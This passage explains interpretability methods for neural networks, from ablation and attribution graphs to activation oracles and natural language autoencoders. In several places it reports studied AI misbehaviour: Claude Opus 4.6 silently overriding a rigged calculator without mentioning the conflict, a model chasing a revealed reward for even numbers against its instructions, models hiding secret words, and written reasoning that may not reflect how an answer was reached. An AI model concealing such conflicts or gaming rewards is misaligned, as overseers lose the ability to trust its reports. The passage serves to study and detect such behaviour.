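Both counts cover the whole collection. If a filter's regions contain 100,000 pixels, lamps take up 60,000 and the two share 20,000, the score is 20,000/140,000, or 0.14. Bau and colleagues count a filter as a lamp detector if its score for lamps is above 0.04. This threshold is low, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their pixels. A different threshold would change the number of detectors, but the researchers report that it would not change which networks have more of them.

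They also checked the labels against human judgement. Raters looked at 15 images with a filter's region highlighted and decided whether a label described most of them. Among filters that people could make sense of, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last layer of filters, and 91% of labels that other people had written. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, because the collection had too few terms for the simple patterns that early filters detect. A filter can only get a label that is in the collection, and one that people had described as detecting horizontal lines came out as "crosswalk". (Software that writes labels in free text escapes this limit but has problems of its own.)

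To test whether single filters have meanings, Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 filters in one layer with 256 random mixtures of them. The next layer can undo this mixing exactly, so the network's answers stay the same, but the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Training had therefore tended to line concepts up with single filters, which a network's accuracy does not guarantee.

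### Switching filters off

Bau, Zhu and colleagues later dissected a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene (*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, 2020). One filter detected airplanes, although none of the training labels marked them. On a separate collection of images, its activation alone distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy. But this doesn't show whether the network uses the filter for anything.

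Ablation measures a filter's influence by switching the filter off. Bau and colleagues did this to each of the 512 filters in the last filter layer, setting its output to zero and leaving the rest of the network alone. They then measured how well the network could still tell one kind of scene from all the others. For ski resorts, accuracy fell most when they removed filters that detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Switching off all four lowered it from 81.4% to 64.0%. The table shows the results for larger groups.

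| Filters switched off | Accuracy, ski resorts against other scenes (chance is 50%) | Accuracy, all 365 kinds of scene (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

So the network recognises ski resorts almost entirely through 20 filters, which hardly matter for the other scenes. The way the filters were selected is unlikely to explain this result, because Bau and colleagues chose them using the training images and measured the drop in accuracy on different images. The pattern also held for the other scenes. On average, switching off the 20 most important filters for a scene reduced accuracy on it to 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 reduced accuracy by 3.6 percentage points.

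In the same paper, Bau and colleagues studied a network that generates pictures of churches. They switched off the 20 filters that overlapped most with trees. The area covered by trees fell by 53.3% across 10,000 pictures, and walls and windows appeared where the trees had been. This showed that the filters help to draw trees, but other filters must do so too, because almost half the tree pixels remained. The researchers also forced 20 door filters to a high activation at a chosen spot. This usually put a door on a building, in a size and style that suited the building, but almost never put one in a tree or in the sky. The effect of a filter therefore depends on what the rest of the network is doing at the time.

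An ablation that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because the unit may be useless or another unit may do the same job. Occlusion has the same problem with duplicate inputs.

### Conductance and activation patching

Ablating thousands of filters one at a time is slow, and the results don't add up to the output. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended integrated gradients to units. Their measure, conductance, is the part of the attribution that passes through a unit y on its way from the inputs to the output:

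Cond(y) = Σi (xi − x′i) × ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂y) × (∂y/∂xi) dα

The first factor inside the integral is how fast the output changes with the unit, and the second is how fast the unit changes with the input. As before, the integral runs along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the case x. The conductances of all the units in a layer add up to the output at x minus the output at x′.

A network could compute the earlier function, x1·x2 + 2·x1, by adding two units, y1 = x1·x2 and y2 = 2·x1. At (3, 2), with a baseline of (0, 0), each unit has a conductance of 6. Half of y1's conductance comes from x1 and half from x2, while all of y2's comes from x1, so the totals for the inputs match the integrated gradients of (9, 3). A network that computed 3·x1 + 1.5·x2, with one unit for each term, would have the same input attributions, but its units would have conductances of 9 and 3. Measuring conductance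 can therefore distinguish networks whose input attributions are the same. It still depends on a baseline, though, and can mislead about small changes in the same way as integrated gradients.

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on 100 photographs, using an object-recognition network with 5,484 filters. They switched off the filters with the highest conductance, one after another, until the network changed its answer. This took 3.7 filters on average and never more than 16. With an earlier measure of influence, switching off the top ten filters changed the answer for only five of the 100 photographs.

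They also compared several measures with how far the score fell when a single filter was turned off. Conductance had a correlation of 0.79 with that fall. The gradient multiplied by the activation had a higher correlation, 0.92, though they point out that removing filters one at a time favours this measure. The activation alone, which is how strongly a filter responded to a photograph, had a correlation of 0.07, so it was almost no guide to how much the answer depended on that filter.

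In a network that judged whether reviews were positive or negative, Dhamdhere and colleagues found that a relatively large number of filters influenced each answer, so a few filters are not always enough to explain one. Conductance was also slow to compute, so they tested only 100 photographs. In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) showed that a unit's total conductance equals integrated gradients calculated at the hidden layer, and gave a version that runs on larger problems.

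Activation patching replaces the baseline with a second real input. A researcher runs the network on inputs A and B, then runs it on A again with one unit's activation changed to the value it had on B. If the output moves towards the output for B, the unit accounts for some of the difference between the two outputs. In the example, if A is (3, 2) and B is (1, 2), the outputs are 12 and 4. On B, y1 is 2. Using that value in the run on A gives 2 + 6 = 8, so y1 accounts for half the difference.

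Patching gives the filter a value that the network does produce, whereas setting it to zero may put it in a state that never otherwise occurs. The combination of activations can still be unnatural, because the other units are responding to A. The measured influence also depends on the choice of B, just as an attribution depends on its baseline.

### Grad-CAM: from filters to a heat map

*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a way to turn the influence of filters into a picture. It is easiest to derive for a network whose last step averages each filter's activations over the image, multiplies each average by a weight, and adds the results. If Ak(p) is the activation of filter k at position p, and there are N positions, then

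score = Σk wk × [ (1/N) Σp Ak(p) ]

Since this is only a sum, the order of adding makes no difference, and the same score is

score = (1/N) Σp [ Σk wk × Ak(p) ]

The second bracket is the contribution of position p, and a map of these contributions accounts exactly for the score. Most networks have a more complicated last step and no single weight for each filter, so Grad-CAM sets wk to the gradient of the score with respect to Ak(p), averaged over all positions. In the simple network, this gives the original weights, apart from a constant factor. Grad-CAM then sets negative contributions to zero and enlarges the map to the size of the image.

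Suppose two filters have weights of 0.5 and −0.2. At one spot their activations are 4 and 3, so the spot contributes 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. At another spot the activations are 1 and 5, so it contributes 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.5, which Grad-CAM sets to 0. If these were the only two spots, the score in the simple network would be their average, (1.4 − 0.5)/2 = 0.45. The map would show the first spot as bright but would not show that the second had lowered the score from 0.7. On an X-ray, the missing spot could be a region of healthy lung that counted against pneumonia.

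The map is also coarse. In the network that recognised ski resorts, the last layer of filters has only 14 by 14 positions. Outside the simple network, the weights describe only the effect of small changes in the activations. For example, if a filter adds to the score only the amount by which its activation exceeds 1, an activation of 1.1 adds 0.1, but the gradient times the activation is 1.1.

A Grad-CAM map shows where the influential filters were active but not what they detect. To learn that, someone has to examine the filters themselves, which works only if each filter detects one thing.

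### Units with several meanings

A single filter often responds to more than one concept. In their 2017 study, Bau and colleagues noted that one filter could pass the cut-off for several concepts, and they kept only the best match. One of the filters they pictured was active on both horses and dogs. The problem is worse in language models, where single neurons commonly respond to many unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, called superposition. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts.

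In a layer with two neurons and three concepts, snow might produce the activations (1, 0), trees (0, 1), and houses (0.6, 0.8). An engineer who switches off the first neuron to remove snow also damages the layer's representation of houses. If she reads the activations (0.6, 0.8), she cannot tell whether the picture contains a house or a mix of snow and trees.

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts. It is a small extra network that takes a layer's activations x, converts them into a much longer list of numbers f, and then tries to rebuild x from that list. Each number in the list is the activation of a "feature", which the researchers hope will match one concept. The autoencoder's training minimises

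loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σi fi

where x̂ is the rebuilt version of x, the features cannot be negative, and λ is a number that the researcher picks. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for using features, which pushes most of them to zero.

The penalty resolves the ambiguity in the example. With λ = 0.2, the lowest loss for reconstructing (0.6, 0.8) from the house feature alone is 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19, with the feature set to 0.9. The lowest loss from snow and trees is 0.02 + 0.24 = 0.26, with the features set to 0.5 and 0.7. The autoencoder therefore uses the house feature. This relies on the assumption that few concepts are present at a time, which is reasonable but could be wrong in a given case. The penalty also causes some reconstruction error, because setting the house feature to its true value of 1 would raise the loss to 0.20. A list too short to cover every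 concept adds more error.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) treats such features as units, like neurons and filters, so researchers can ask the same two questions about them, though the answers aren't always clearer. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that a model completed with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. Each feature covered only some of the contexts in which a person might write "during", and the features became more specific as the list of features got longer. A general feature can also leave out cases that more specific features cover. For example, it might cover every American city except New York and Los Angeles.

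### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, used features to trace the steps of a calculation. A language model of the usual kind alternates between attention layers, which move information from earlier words to later ones, and MLP layers (short for multi-layer perceptron), which process the information at each word. The researchers trained a substitute for the MLP layers, a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder. Its features read the input to one layer and help to predict the outputs of that layer and all later ones. The loss again has two parts:

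loss = Σℓ ‖yℓ − ŷℓ‖² + λ Σi tanh(c × ‖Wi‖ × ai)

Here yℓ is the true output of MLP layer ℓ, ŷℓ is the prediction, ai is the activation of feature i, ‖Wi‖ is the size of the weights through which it acts, and c is another number that the researchers pick. The function tanh levels off at 1, so increasing the activation of an already strongly active feature adds almost nothing to the penalty. The penalty is therefore close to a count of the active features.

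For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, of which 235 were active at each word on average. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. For a smaller research model with 18 layers, 10 million features brought the error down to 11.5%. Even that is enough to cause trouble, because errors build up from layer to layer. When the transcoder ran in place of the small model's own MLP layers, its most likely next word matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. (These were prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident.)

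To study one prompt, the researchers add an error node to the substitute model for whatever its features miss at each point, and they fix the attention pattern at the values it had in the real model. The substitute then gives exactly the real model's output. Because they built it to do this, the match is no evidence that it works in the same way.

The researchers then draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the active features, the words of the prompt, the error nodes and the possible next words. The strength of an arrow from one feature to another is the first feature's activation times the weight that connects them, and the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. A short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so they remove the least influential nodes. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by 20%.

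*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. The graph also contained a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seemed to use a shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning.

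A graph of this kind describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the real one. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. They also used a form of activation patching. They found the California features with a prompt about Oakland, then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones while the model processed the Dallas prompt. The model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas features carried the name of the state to the next step, because activating the California features would not have produced "Sacramento" if the model had only memorised "Dallas, Austin".

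Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. They judged what counted as satisfying themselves, without a fixed standard. The published examples are the successes, and even in those the graph shows only a small part of what the model did.

Broader tests gave mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of switching off the first feature in the real model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. When they changed a feature in both the substitute and the real model, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged over the following layers. Some of the agreement in the case studies is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers usually tried the change at several layers and used the layer with the largest effect.

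The method's largest gap is that it treats attention as fixed and does not explain it. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph linked the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year.

Other researchers can now look for such failures themselves. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that draws these graphs for models whose weights are public. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues have since published replications and extensions with Google DeepMind and three other organisations.

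### The words a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Anthropic's researchers described a different way in. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* starts from the words that a model might say and works backwards to the activations that would make it say them. The tool is called the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of gradients. For each layer, the researchers calculated how fast every number in the model's final layer changes with every number in that layer, at the same word and at all later ones. They then averaged the results over a thousand prompts:

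J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

where h stands for the list of numbers that the model holds at a given word. Multiplying a layer's numbers by J gives a rough forecast of the final layer, and the model's own last step turns that forecast into a ranking of words. The averaging matters because it picks out what an activation tends to make the model say across many situations, rather than its effect in one.

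When a Claude model is given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens lists "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model used it, the researchers replaced only the spider component of the activations with the corresponding ant component. The answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that needed a similar unspoken step, the swap produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

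These word-linked components, which the paper calls the J-space, make up at most 10% of the variation in the activations, but they seem to matter far more than their size suggests. For 90 prompts, the researchers measured the whole pattern that stood for the unspoken step and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the much larger outside part did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped it from acting through the J-space further on.

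Another experiment distinguishes what a component responds to from what it causes more clearly than any of the work on images. The researchers gave the model four kinds of task on passages in Spanish and other languages, then replaced the component for the passage's language with the one for another language. When they replaced Spanish with French, the model answered "French" when asked to name the language, and its example of a famous author in that language changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect when a sentence in another language interrupted the text. The lens had listed the name of the language about equally often in all four tasks. Someone who read only the lens would have concluded that the model was using the word "Spanish" in every task, although two of them did not depend on it.

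The paper compares this to the global workspace theory of the human brain, in which a small amount of information becomes available to many mental processes at once. The comparison is contentious, but the experiments don't depend on it. The lens mostly finds concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and swaps fail more often when the original concept was only weakly present. According to Anthropic, most of what a model does, including grammar and the recall of simple facts, does not involve the J-space. Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic studying its own models, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

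### What a measured cause offers

Suppose a developer finds a filter in her pneumonia network whose active region closely overlaps the word "PORTABLE". The network may ignore the filter, so the overlap, like the bright patch in Zech's heat map, is something she still has to test. If she switches the filter off and the scores for portable scans fall, she learns that the label affects the score, much as she would by erasing the word. She has also found a part of the network that she could change, but she would need to test separately whether the change holds up over many cases and what else it breaks.

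Even a careful measurement of a component's influence applies only to the kind of input tested. The filters that add a door to a wall do nothing in the sky, and the component for "Spanish" determines one answer but has no effect on another. Measuring influence also requires access to the network's internal numbers and the skill to alter them. An auditor could demand that access and repeat a developer's experiment, but a radiologist or a patient would have to trust the result.

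It is hard to say how much of a network remains unexplained, because each figure measures something different. A reconstruction error of 21.7% does not mean that people understand the other 78.3%, since the features still need labels, and the labels can be wrong. Researchers can check the labels of addition features by running every possible sum. Ameisen and colleagues found numerous mistakes in labels they had based on text examples alone. For example, they had labelled a feature as representing any sum ending in 5, when it represented only the addition of a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

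The unexplained part can also be largest where an explanation would be most useful. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for software that searches for passwords, disguised by scrambled spelling and capitals. The model refused, but almost every node over the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

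## Can another system explain a network truthfully in words?

Many people who act on a network's output have no use for heat maps or lists of feature activations and would rather have an explanation in words. Researchers have therefore built systems that write about another network's decisions. Most of these systems are language models or smaller networks trained on human sentences, so their text is usually fluent even when it is based on little information about the network.

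Suppose such a system writes, "The network predicted pneumonia because of the cloudy patch in the left lung." If the X-ray shows no patch, a radiologist can immediately see that the sentence is wrong about the image. If the patch is there but the high score came from the word "PORTABLE", the sentence is wrong about the network, and nobody can discover that by looking at the X-ray. Whether the system can avoid being wrong about the network depends on what it receives from the network and what its training rewards.

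### Sentences that fit the answer

Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, built a system that completes sentences such as "This is a western grebe because...". The writer receives the species that a bird-recognition network predicted, along with 8,192 numbers that summarise the photograph, taken from the network's second-to-last layer. It learned from 11,788 photographs of 200 species, each with five sentences by people who were describing the bird and not explaining anyone's decision. In simplified form, training minimises

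loss = −Σt ln p(wordt | earlier words, photo, species) − λ × p(species | sentence)

The first term rewards the system for reproducing the human descriptions. For the second, a separate program predicts the species from the finished sentence alone, and the reward is higher when the prediction is correct. This favours distinctive details, such as the red eye that separates a western grebe from a Laysan albatross. The program correctly identified the species from 59% of the system's sentences, compared with 22% for a version that only described the photograph.

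The loss does not depend on how the network reached its answer. Hendricks and colleagues acknowledge this, distinguishing "introspection" explanations, which might mention that filter 2 has a high activation, from "justification" explanations, which relate the answer to visible evidence. They chose justification because it may be more useful to people who don't know how image networks work.

When the researchers gave the explanation system a photograph of a cliff swallow wrongly labelled as a painted bunting, a much more colourful bird, its sentence mentioned colours that were not in the photograph. So if a network mistakes a swallow for a bunting, the explanation may supply false evidence for the mistake. Expert approval offers little protection against such errors. Two experienced bird watchers ranked sentences from five versions of the system for 91 photographs, with 1 as the best rank.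 The full system had an average rank of 2.78, and a version that received only the species name, and no information about the photograph, was slightly worse at 2.92.

Two years later, *Grounding Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2018) added a checker. The system writes 100 candidate sentences, splits them into phrases such as "red beak", and looks for each phrase in the photograph. Another network, trained on sentences with deliberately altered details, scores how well the phrases match what the system found. This makes the text more likely to be true of the bird. But if the classifier recognised cardinals by the branches they sit on, the system could still write a sentence about the red beak, and that sentence would pass the check.

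### Reasons borrowed from human players

In the 1980s video game Frogger, a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river. *Rationalization* (2017) proposed to explain a program's moves in this game by treating explanation as translation from the program's internal state into English.

In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) trained such a translator on real speech. Sixty people played the game, which paused for ten seconds after each move so they could explain it aloud. They explained more than 2,000 moves. The translator receives the contents of the board and the frog's position, last move and remaining lives, and learns to produce what a player would have said. One of its reasons was "I move to the left so I can jump onto the next log."

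The text can be wrong about the program because a program may make the same move as a person for quite different reasons. Ehsan and colleagues accept this, writing that their method gives up accuracy about how the agent decides in return for speed, and that non-experts can easily follow the reasons it gives.

They tested the reasons on 128 people, who watched five moves and rated three reasons for each: one from the translator, one picked at random from the players' recordings, and one that three researchers had chosen as the best human reason. The ratings covered whether a reason justified the move and whether it helped people understand why the frog had behaved as it did. The translator's reasons scored much higher than the random ones but lower than the best human ones. But human players had made the moves in the videos, so the reasons had no program's decision to match, and the study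 could measure only whether the reasons were plausible. An earlier round of the project, described in *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), also relied on viewers' opinions, measuring how satisfied 53 people were with three styles of explanation.

In a second study, Ehsan and colleagues asked 65 people to compare two versions of the translator. One received only the 7 by 7 squares around the frog, and the other received the whole board. The whole-board version gave 48 people more confidence in the frog's ability, while 15 chose the other. Yet the researchers had found that a program could learn to play well using only the small window. If the whole-board translator explained such a program's moves, it could cite logs that the program had no information about, and people would probably still find its reasons more convincing than those based on the small window.

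Inaccurate explanations can still be useful. In MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020), Mark Riedl, one of the researchers, described watching AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, against the champion Lee Sedol. The commentators talked about what AlphaGo was seeing and thinking. Riedl said the program didn't work that way, but that he needed the commentary to understand what was happening. Text that is false of the program can help a viewer follow the game, but it can't serve an engineer who wants to fix the program.

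### Turning charts into prose

A language model can also write an explanation from attributions, which at least come from the network. But the attributions may be misleading in the same ways as heat maps and Shapley values, and the language model may misdescribe them. A program could catch some misdescriptions by comparing each number and sign in the text with the table of attributions.

Accurate prose can still make the limits of an attribution harder to notice. "The input x pushed the output up" is a natural way to describe a positive SHAP value. Many people would infer that a larger x would push the output up further, but the impossibility theorem shows that this inference is unreliable.

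In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) measured how people respond to explanations written by a language model. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, explain seven charts, including SHAP plots, a LIME chart and heat maps. The model received a picture of each chart and background on the network and its task. The 128 participants rated every chart twice, once with the model's text and once without. On a five-point scale, agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 with the text, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. The gains were largest among people with the least experience of such charts, who are the least likely to spot a mistake in the text.

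These are ratings of how well people felt they understood. Truss and colleagues did not ask participants to predict what a network would do, and they did not include deliberately wrong explanations, which might have raised the ratings just as much. Some of the gain in trust may also have had little to do with the charts. The researchers had instructed the model to mention any known improvements in accuracy, so the text for a circuit-board inspection system told participants that its heat maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. (Whether explanations do improve decisions is a separate matter, with its own experiments.)

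### Labels for neurons

In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used one language model to label the neurons of another. Their procedure has three steps.

1. Explain. A language model receives passages of text with a neuron's activation at each word, and writes a short label for what the neuron responds to.
2. Simulate. A language model receives the label and a passage, but not the activations, and guesses the activation at each word.
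3. Score. A program calculates the correlation between the guesses and the real activations.

With ai for the real activation at word i, si for the guess, and ā and s̄ for their averages, the score is

r = Σ (ai − ā)(si − s̄) / √[ Σ (ai − ā)² × Σ (si − s̄)² ]

A perfect label gives a score of 1, and guesses unrelated to the activations give about 0. Suppose a neuron responds mainly to white things, but the model labels it "winter" after reading about skiing. On the passage "They skied through snow", the real activations are 0, 2, 0 and 8, with an average of 2.5. The guesses based on "winter" are 0, 4, 0 and 10, with an average of 3.5. The products of the paired differences from these averages add up to 53. The squared differences add up to 43 for the activations and 67 for the guesses, so the score is 53/√(43 × 67) = 0.99. The table compares this label with a better one.

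| Passage | Real activations | Guesses from "winter" | Score | Guesses from "white things" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They skied through snow | 0, 2, 0, 8 | 0, 4, 0, 10 | 0.99 | 0, 0, 0, 10 | 0.97 |
| Milk spilled on snow | 8, 0, 0, 8 | 0, 0, 0, 10 | 0.58 | 10, 0, 0, 10 | 1.00 |

The wrong label scores slightly higher than the better one on the first passage, and only the sentence about milk shows that label is wrong. The score therefore depends heavily on which passages are in the test. Anthropic's researchers had the same problem with the labels for their addition features.

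This scoring penalizes labels that predict the wrong activations, which the training of the bird and Frogger systems could not do. But it checks only what a neuron responds to, so a label can score 1.00 even if the neuron has no effect on what the model writes.

The features of a sparse autoencoder also need labels. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes labelling as the slowest stage of working with these features, and the stage where the work becomes less reliable, because labels are tested by how well they predict activations. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) labels features without using examples. It inserts a feature's direction, the pattern of activation that the feature stands for, into a language model, which completes the phrase "The target concept is:". But the model learned to do this from reference labels, so it could also learn their mistakes.

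### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put placeholder symbols in the oracle's prompt and, near the start of its calculation, added the activation v to the oracle's own numbers h at each placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

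The factor ‖h‖/‖v‖ rescales the inserted activation v to the same norm as h, the activation already there. A plain-language question follows, such as "Is this sentiment positive?"

The oracle was trained on about a million examples. In some, it answered questions about instructions given to the other model. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest it supplied the words just before or after the point where the activation came from. The researchers knew the right answers from the text, which made the training practical. But this training rewards answers that are true of the text, so an oracle could get most of the reward by working out what the text was and answering from that. Researchers call this text inversion.

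To test for more than that, Karvonen and colleagues took 20 copies of a model, each trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it, and questioned the oracle about activations from prompts that did not contain the word. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used a model's internal numbers. In another test, they trained models on made-up biographies of 100 people and gave them only a name. When asked for facts such as the person's favourite food, the oracles were right about 14% of the time for three openly available models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The openly available models themselves got more than 80% right when asked directly.

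The oracles can recover information that is not in the text, but most of their answers in these tests were wrong. The researchers note that an oracle will usually answer even when its confidence is low. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) adds that the answers don't indicate how certain the oracle is, and that asking it to state its confidence helped little. For oracles with steered activations, meaning activations altered while the oracle ran, the oracle's written confidence gave almost no information about whether it was right.

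### Rebuilding the activation from the text

A natural language autoencoder tries to do without known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a few paragraphs of text, z. The reconstructor receives only the text and tries to rebuild the activation, ĥ(z). Training reduces the average of

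loss = ‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

Training rewards the verbaliser more when its text lets the reconstructor match the original activation more closely. Before this reward training, both copies learn from Claude's summaries of the text that led up to each activation. Without this stage, some early runs produced garbled text that still improved the reconstruction. The finished systems recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations, compared with 30–40% after training on the summaries alone.

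A good reconstruction does not prove that the text is a good explanation. The text could identify an activation without describing what is in it, just as a shelf number identifies a library book without describing its contents. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev, who independently built a similar system. Its texts identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But simple linear classifiers were better than the system at sorting the same activations into categories, and Chalnev saw the high retrieval rate mostly as confirmation that the training loop worked.

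Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for a hidden code by rewording the text, shuffling its points and translating it into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the text's ordinary meaning. They also found that a substantial share of the claims they checked about the input were false. For example, one text named a particular chronicle of the Joseon dynasty, but the input discussed Korean historical records without mentioning that chronicle. The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstruction improved.

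The reward may explain why, because a false detail on the right subject can help to rebuild the activation. Deleting true claims from the text damaged the reconstruction most, but deleting false claims on a related subject did more damage than deleting false claims on an unrelated one. The researchers advise people to look for general themes and for claims that recur over several neighbouring words, since both were more often true.

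Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to correct the reward. In a short final stage of training, a language model checked the verbaliser's claims against the input, and the verbaliser gained reward for true claims and lost it for false ones. The claims became substantially more accurate. But when the researchers applied this reward from the start, the text became vague and full of hedges, an easy way to avoid false claims.

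Text inversion is a weaker objection here than it might seem. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave the same prompt to three copies of a model, each hiding a different word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). The verbaliser produced a different answer for each copy, so it cannot have been working from the prompt alone. Across twelve such copies, it named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues subtracted the original model's activations from those of the copy with the secret, and recovered the word for most of the copies they tested.

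Claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check because they cannot be verified from the input alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for independent evidence. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 used a calculator that the researchers had rigged to return 492, but reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The verbaliser's text suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this account by showing that features for "ends with 91" were already active while the model was processing the question.

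The researchers also edited the text and tested whether the model's behaviour changed to match. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the verbaliser's text mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese", rebuilt activations from the old and new texts, and added the difference to the model's activation at the end of the first line. If the change was large enough, the model stopped ending the second line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

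A sceptic could object that adding anything to do with mice makes a model more likely to write "mouse". Another of their experiments avoids this problem. The model was supposed to give an odd number, but its instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and it nearly always gave an even one. When the researchers edited the verbaliser's text to describe even numbers as penalised, the model gave odd numbers much more often. A random change to the activation had less effect. The edited words did not appear in the answer, so this is better evidence that the text had captured something the model was using.

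### Which words depend on the calculation

If two networks produce the same outputs through different calculations, explanations tied to those calculations should differ too.

The Frogger reasons would stay the same if the network chose the same move by a different calculation, since they depend only on the board and the move. The bird sentences could change a little, because the system that writes them receives numbers from inside the network, but nothing in that system's training would make the change informative. Prose written from attributions would change if the attributions did. But networks that calculate differently can have the same attributions, and a system that received only those numbers could not tell the networks apart. A neuron's label would change if the neuron responded to different things, but not if the only change was in how later layers used it.

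Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders have the closest connection to the network they explain, because they take its activations as input. The autoencoder's connection is the closer of the two, since its text must contain enough information to rebuild the activation, and a researcher can edit the text and test the effect on the network. But the verbaliser, which writes the text, is itself a language model with its own tendencies. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* describes results in which the explanations drew on the verbaliser's own processing rather than the network's.

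Even when text has a real connection to a model's calculation, it may not help anyone predict what the model will do. Bazzani and Mossing gave a small language model, Qwen3-8B, 31 multiple-choice questions, each with a black square beside one option. The square marked the right answer in the first 30 questions and a wrong one in the last. When the model got the last question wrong, the researchers removed the square and ran the model again to see whether the square had caused the error. They then asked another language model to work out the cause from the verbaliser's text alone. The second model's success rate stopped improving early in the verbaliser's training, and none of the researchers' improvements to the method raised it much.

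They also cite an experiment in which several methods of reading activations, including this one, were no better than the written conversation alone for predicting whether changing the prompt would change the model's behaviour. One explanation they offer is that activations contain little information about what the model would have done with a different input. If so, better-written explanations won't solve the problem, and a developer who wants to know whether the square mattered should remove it and run the model again.

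## Is a language model's account of its own reasoning true?

The easiest way to get an explanation in words is to ask the model that gave the answer, and many researchers rely on the text it produces. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that of 1,000 papers that used models' written reasoning, 244 also treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, 38% (16 of 42) did so.

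A chain of thought, the working that a model writes before its answer, becomes part of the input for that answer and can change it. A justification requested afterwards comes too late to affect the answer. It may still be true, because the model still has access to the numbers it computed while answering, but ordinary training does little to reward it for reporting them accurately.

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer may also be a false account of how the model reached that answer. The model may have computed the answer before writing the first sentence, in which case the reasoning is an argument for that answer.

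### How Claude adds 36 and 59

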